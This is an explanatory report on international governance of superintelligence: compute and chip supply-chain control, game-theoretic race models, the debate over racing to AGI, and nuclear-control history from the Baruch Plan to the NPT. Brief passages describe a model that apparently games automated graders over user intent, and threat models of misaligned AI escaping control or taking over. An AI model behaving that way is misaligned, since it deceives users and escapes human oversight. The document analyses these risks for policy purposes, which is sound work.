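# Governing the transition to machine superintelligence: international cooperation and the sharing of the benefits

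## What superintelligence is and why its arrival is hard to govern

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thinking. Such a system would outdo leading lawyers, chemists and most other specialists at their own work, so a chess program that beats every living grandmaster does not qualify. Governing the arrival of superintelligence means settling who may build it, under what checks, and who gains from it. No government can settle this alone, because the developers, the chip factories and the people who bear the risk are in different countries.

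### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and most forecasters expect it to arrive before superintelligence. An AGI could keep a firm's accounts and translate its manuals about as well as the employees who do those jobs now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, describes what he expects within a few years as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines 100 million of them, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. Anyone who has the software and enough chips can run many copies of such a system, so the first one would amount to a very large workforce.

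A recent change in official US usage has made the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* explains the change as an attempt to repair the technology's public image. According to the legal summary in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, SI takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which includes spam filters. The president's science adviser has to propose a new definition, but for now a US document about "SI" may have nothing to do with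 superintelligence.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Failures can be mundane. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted. He found it very good at producing work that an automated grader would score highly, which is not the same as doing what the user wants. This is one reviewer's judgment of one model, and in an office tool the fault wastes someone's afternoon. If a system could outthink its supervisors, they might never notice that it was pursuing something they didn't intend.

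Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and often compare data centres by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion.

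Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Claude already writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. That figure doesn't show who decides which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects that each version of Claude will soon build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Progress could then speed itself up, leaving governments less time to react.

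### Where AI stood in December 2026

Four years before Amodei's essay, models could barely write a coherent line of code. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that by September 1, 2026, the best closed models could finish tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours about half the time. Closed models are those whose makers sell access but keep the trained system to themselves. In November the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown announced that GPT-6.2 Astra, available for $20 a month, surpasses top human intelligence in some domains, which falls short of superintelligence because it is only some. The leading developers are American. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site, shows that US companies made all ten of the models that users rated highest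 in blind comparisons on the website Arena in the week to November 22. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, but by the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader to Kimi K3 in only about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons.

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The lag between closed and open models matters for governance because it is roughly how long a new capability stays in the hands of a few companies that a government could regulate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days by finding the first public closed model that had reached an open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, or about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.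 Other measures give slightly longer lags than three months. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index, and Mozilla gets 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models complete. All of these compare models on public release, and companies may have had stronger ones in private, so their real lead could be longer.

### Three problems

Safety from an uncontrolled AI system is what economists call a public good, because if one person has it, everyone does, whoever paid for it. It also depends on the least careful developer. Suppose four developers test their systems for six months and a fifth skips the tests. If the fifth system escapes control, or thieves copy it, the harm reaches the customers of all five and people who never used any of the systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues,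 2024) gives the example of a model that designs new pathogens, whose designs could spread far beyond where it was run. The four careful firms, meanwhile, have lost half a year of sales. Each developer therefore has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. Theorists have also modelled this race dynamic mathematically.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. On Raschka's figures, that would let American companies slow down by about three months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian quotes this passage and doubts that a longer lead would help. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a longer lead is always better.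 Chinese models have tested months behind American ones for the past year without easing American fears, which is decent evidence for Qian's view that the fear does not track the measured gap.

A second difficulty is that if AI can do most mental work better than people can, income may move from wages to whoever owns the systems and the chips. Amodei expects very fast growth in that case, and warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Ownership of the chips is already concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

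The market for the models themselves looks more open, at least at first. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares in percent. Ten equal firms score 1,000, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the use of frontier models at only about 1,150, with no provider above 19 percent. If that lasts, competition could pass much of the gain on to users through low prices. But Akimitsu's data come from OpenRouter, a single marketplace that routes developers' requests to different models, and use is a poor guide to earnings there. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of its activity in July 2026, whereas closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models in mid-2025,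 according to Tom's Hardware, though the different dates make this a loose comparison. When measured by country instead of by firm, the development of frontier models scores above 5,000, because almost all of it happens in the United States and China. Competition among firms adds little to tax revenue in countries that have none of these firms.

The powers needed to stop a reckless developer or find a terrorist with a dangerous model would also serve a tyrant. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, but the same proposal asks for protection against political favouritism, because an official could use that power to punish a company for displeasing the president. He worries more about governments using AI themselves. A fully automated drone force might carry out unlawful orders that soldiers would sometimes refuse, and an AI could infer the private details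 of every citizen's life from data already on sale. He also warns about companies, including those in his own industry, and concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of the technology. Milder measures carry some of the same risk. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through its chips, list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the centralisation of power among the possible harms.

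A remedy for one of these problems can easily worsen another. A single project under one authority would end the race but would also concentrate income and power. Publishing every model would spread both widely, including to hurried developers and terrorists. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats controlling a machine cleverer than its makers, the race to build it and the division of its benefits as parts of one question. He also proposes a common good principle, that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

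### Why chips are the usual point of control

Building AI takes data, algorithms, compute, and people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that only compute is easy to govern. A published algorithm is easy to copy, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, and its owner can cut that user off. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips in one place, with power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide.

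The chips also come from very few firms. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make the logic chips that do the calculating. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic, and TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package. Akimitsu collects the market shares for 2025:

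| Step | Supplier | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge logic chips | factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% between them |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% |
| Finished AI accelerators | Nvidia | about 86% |

On the concentration index, packaging scores 8,100 and lithography 10,000. Some of these steps are better targets for regulation than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that four American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025 and 80 to 85 percent of the packaging, but only about 11 percent of the advanced logic. The rest of the logic went into phones, personal computers and similar products. A limit on memory or packaging would therefore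 fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit on logic chips would affect much of the electronics industry. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an AI agreement, concludes that so few plants exist that governments could track every new chip from the factory onwards, or in the worst case halt production.

Export controls have already shown some of this leverage. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American rules effectively closed that market. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. China can apply pressure too. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers need in small amounts, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

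Controls on chips do little to restrict a model that is already public, since running a model takes far less compute than training it. They still have some effect, because large models can require a lot of hardware to run. Mozilla suggests 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, and few people own that many. Better algorithms are a more lasting worry because they reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Sastry and colleagues also warn that small specialised models may be dangerous without needing a large data centre.

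This concentration may fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it a window of opportunity, which China is trying to close by investing in its own chip industry. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that relies on monitoring the chip supply chain, acknowledges that China is developing its own. The data centre in Inner Mongolia runs on Huawei's chips. But Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's total output of computing power will be roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028.

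## Why a race makes developers less careful: a mathematical model and its critics

A race makes AI developers less careful, and how much less depends on how close the competitors are and how much each would mind losing. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman derived a short formula for this relationship in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which *AI & Society* published in 2016.

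### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

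A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

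Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by D, and both know it. The leader picks a safety level s. If the rival accepts defeat, it gets 1 − e when the leader's system works and nothing when it doesn't, which averages s(1 − e). To win instead, the rival has to set its own safety just below s − D, and that is then its chance of success. Overtaking pays when

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

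The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the rival to overtake it. This level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This is the paper's result for teams that know each other's capabilities.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20 percent. If enmity is 1, meaning each side considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, the risk is 80 percent.

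The leader can't add more caution, because the rival stays right behind it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) obtains the same formula as a special case of a larger model, and also shows that the rival chooses a level of safety equal to (1 − e) times the leader's. In the example with e = 0.5, the rival's safety is 0.2, just low enough to cancel the leader's advantage in capability.

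Both teams end up worse off than they need to be. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if both chose total safety. But a promise to be safe would not hold by itself. If the leader committed to total safety, the rival could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8.

### More teams and better information

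For races in general, Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

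| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as the field grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, but only the top two determine the risk in this case, so most of the 72 would hardly affect it. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, a larger field is safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble under those conditions and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

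Surprisingly, the risk in the model is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At full enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is at least as dangerous as private knowledge, where each team knows only its own, because a team that sees a close rival will cut its precautions. Private knowledge can be more dangerous when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams and both enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) at 0.25, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 87 percent if they are private.

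### How the results change with the assumptions

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors add luck, so that a higher score only makes winning more likely. When a small lead does little to improve a team's chance of winning, the team gains little by cutting corners and takes more care. Public knowledge of capabilities then becomes safer than private knowledge. In their worked example, the switch comes at about the point where a lead of 0.2 in score wins 77 percent of the time. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and his co-authors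 chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are a weak test of it.

In the 2013 model, a bigger lead always makes the race safer, which gives some support to the American policy of holding China back. That result may not hold once countries can choose when to deploy. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model that choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and find that a laggard in a moderately hostile contest doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper's results also imply that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

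The assumption that developers gain speed at a fixed rate by giving up safety is also open to doubt. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued in September 2026 that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably and that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. If he is right, some safety pays for itself. That is plausible for ordinary reliability, but much less so for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue or a fault that customers can't see and so can't penalise.

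Slowing down may also delay a laboratory less than expected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that halves the share of its compute going to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent. The laboratory arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total compute keeps doubling every six months. This delay of about four months is still longer than the three-month lead of American models over the best Chinese one on Raschka's measure.

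The result in *Racing to the Precipice* also depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts everyone equally, since the rival gambles partly because the leader's carelessness already endangers it. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead places the risk only on the developer that skips precautions. In the two-team example, if the rival kept its 0.5 even when the leader's system failed, overtaking would be worthwhile only once the leader's safety passed 0.7, so the risk would be 30 percent instead of 60. Private risk doesn't remove the pressure altogether, though. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid kind that built up a risk to themselves alone, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Fear of falling behind and the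 opponent's behaviour helped to drive the unsafe choices, beyond the players' taste for risk. Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so this is better evidence about the motive than about how often companies would act on it.

### Races in which developers can change course

Teams in the 2013 model choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold each other back out of self-interest, without government intervention. Between these extremes, either racing or restraint can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder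 when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

The same economists had looked at trust a few months earlier in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit, there is a limit to how far they go. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a type that never stops. In the 2013 model, knowing about a rival makes the race more dangerous because a team learns only whom it must beat. In the later models, firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival hold back can do the same. This makes the later models a better guide to agreements and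 inspections.

Gan tries to estimate the size of these effects. In Gan's model, three laboratories go through a period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut that chance to 4.1 percent. These numbers are weak evidence about the real risk, because the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed.

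Comparisons within the model are more useful. Making every laboratory spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, so in this setting a speed limit reduces risk far more than a safety budget. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces it little, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

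### The case for racing

American officials have argued for speed mostly by pointing to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He added, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*). House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same argument against hurried legislation, saying it would mean that the US "will lose the race to China" (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

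In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). In September he said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check a Chinese promise. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He objects to binding the United States while China stays free, but he is not hostile to all caution. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace that month, he told them to "go ahead". In May he had called talks with China on common interests "worthwhile", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

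In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument for racing, which they oppose. It assumes that AGI is achievable soon and that whoever controls it while others don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else). It also assumes that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or likely to start. Supporters can add that AI would bring great benefits, which are better early than late, and that alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and to help with the work.

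In the 2013 model, Bessent's position corresponds to enmity close to 1, and a lead of a few months corresponds to a small D. This combination produces the most dangerous race the formula describes. It also makes gambling rational for each side, because a country that considers defeat as bad as disaster loses nothing by cutting precautions.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all of these premises, then list five routes from AI to catastrophe: takeover by misaligned systems, misuse of obedient systems by the people who control them, a war to stop a rival's project, an accumulation of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines under competitive pressure. Solving alignment addresses only the first. The other four require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to establish however capable the AI is.

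They also argue that racing undermines the safety research its supporters count on. A test that exposes a dangerous model is of little use to a country that won't stop. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. This is a good answer to the argument that safety research needs powerful systems, because a slower developer still gets those systems and has longer to study them.

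The critics also question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. A very advanced system might overwhelm today's AI but not a rival system slightly behind it, and rivals can stay close by stealing models or training on their outputs. In September 2026, for example, US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems. A sudden burst of recursive self-improvement could still turn a lead of months into a huge one. The critics reply that people are also most likely to lose control during such a burst, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

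Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put survival first. If so, an American project would threaten to neutralize China's and Russia's nuclear deterrents, and both would have reason to attack it before it succeeded. A system able to defeat any army would also endanger its own makers if it escaped their control, and control is hardest under the very fast progress that a decisive advantage requires. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters.

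This argument doesn't apply to someone who wants only an ordinary technological lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that, and say that such a lead doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter is much closer to the view they are arguing against.

Both papers represent the dispute as payoffs for two countries. The first three columns below show stages in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, and the order of the numbers in them matters more than their size.

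| Outcome for a country | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Counting the dangers doesn't change that. If the benefits of winning are in doubt, racing and restraint come out equal when the other country holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still at least as good as restraint in every case, so their argument depends on a further claim, that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race, while deterrence and cooperation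 can make that less likely. In 2025 they thought that no real race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers. That judgment looks less secure after the official statements of 2026. The danger of provoking a rival seems real, however. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China pushes ahead in AI because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

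Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Some developers talk as if they face one too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and he answered "I think so".

How much trust a country needs before holding back depends on how much worse racing is than mutual restraint. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be better than even. They concede that a frightened government may rationally race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will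 build it if America abstains, so America builds. If inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent, America would do better to abstain.

A Chinese refusal today doesn't show what China would do under an agreement it could check, so Sacks's case depends on his claim that inspections are impossible. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". The Associated Press reports that, before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said substantive talks would require the United States to first show that safety rules bind its own companies equally.

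## International control of nuclear energy, 1946 to 1970

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem of trust in 1946, when each wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The Americans had the only atomic bombs and offered to surrender them once a system of international control was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed at the start. The talks failed within a year. Two weaker arrangements followed, both of which still exist: an inspection agency in 1957 and a treaty that took effect in 1970. Proposals for the international control of AI borrow from the 1946 negotiations, the agency and the treaty.

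### A world monopoly on dangerous work

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, first considered a ban on bombs policed by inspectors. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they dropped the idea after concluding that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as each country ran its own nuclear industry. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to watch every plant for small diversions of material and guess at the owner's intentions.

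The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own research, including research on weapons. Countries could still operate power stations with fuel from the authority. This would make inspection much easier, because any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would still have some on theirs.

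Part of the scheme rested on Oppenheimer's mistaken belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope, which would leave it usable in a reactor but useless in a bomb. This is impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the negotiations written for its lessons about AI. Without denaturing, the line between safe and dangerous activities is much less clear, and the authority might have had to control power stations as well.

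### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but gave private industry a larger role. In his speech of June 14, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also insisted on "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under his plan, no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

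| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that can make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | They stay in national hands |
| Uranium mining | The authority does it | Private firms do it under supervision | It stays in national hands |
| Punishment | Other countries decide how to respond | Fixed penalties, no veto | Each country's own laws, veto kept |
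| American bombs | Handed over in stages still to be negotiated | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided, and no lesser penalty was likely to stop the violator. But Baruch had told the American public that the point was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

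At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

### Why the talks failed

The order of steps was the main obstacle in the negotiations. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have shown the Americans where Soviet deposits were while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the progress of its research, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Oppenheimer's group had presented this American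 advantage as a strength of the original scheme. In the chapter on the transition, also on Atomic Archive, the group wrote that if the scheme broke down halfway, the plants would still be on American soil and the country would be "in a favorable position".

The Soviet order, which put destroying the bombs before inspections, was just as one-sided. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a larger Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. It would have lost that deterrent before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides. Inspectors with enough access to find a hidden bomb factory would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

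Soviet officials believed the plan would make the American lead permanent. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov called it a device for preserving the American monopoly. A physicist advising the Soviet delegation predicted that the international authority would in practice be American, a reasonable fear when the United States and its allies dominated the UN.

Secrecy made the Americans less willing to bargain. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years. Groves could answer critics by citing information they had no clearance to see, and Truman believed him. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Secrecy also misled the armed forces.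 In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan requiring 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

A plan with a fairer sequence of steps might still have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Papers from Stalin's files show that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet call for permanent inspection bodies, but the Wilson Center cautions that this doesn't mean he thought agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think only very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or Stalin's death in 1945, could have changed the outcome. Historians know less about Soviet decisions than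 American ones, but the early start of Stalin's programme is strong evidence for this view.

### The bargain that lasted

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest approach, Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. It led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, as Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) recounts. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they aren't diverting material to weapons, but it owns no uranium mines and runs no power stations. Governments declare what material they hold, and inspectors check these records using their own measurements, seals and cameras. If the inspectors find discrepancies, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

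The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, set out a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful technology, such as power reactors and isotopes for medicine. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

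The NPT relies on inspecting national industries, which Oppenheimer's group had thought inadequate. It could do so partly because it required much less of the great powers. Boudreaux and colleagues (reviewed in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*) argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other, at which point both gained from stopping other states from joining them.

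The treaty has a good record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons but a poor one on disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, and 191 states have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The IAEA's board has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Iraq is the most worrying case for anyone who wants to copy the model, because it ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since many that could have built them had an American or Soviet ally to protect them.

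The nine nuclear powers had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian (Geo News, 2026, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*). The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without agreement for the third time in a row, this time because of a deadlock over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

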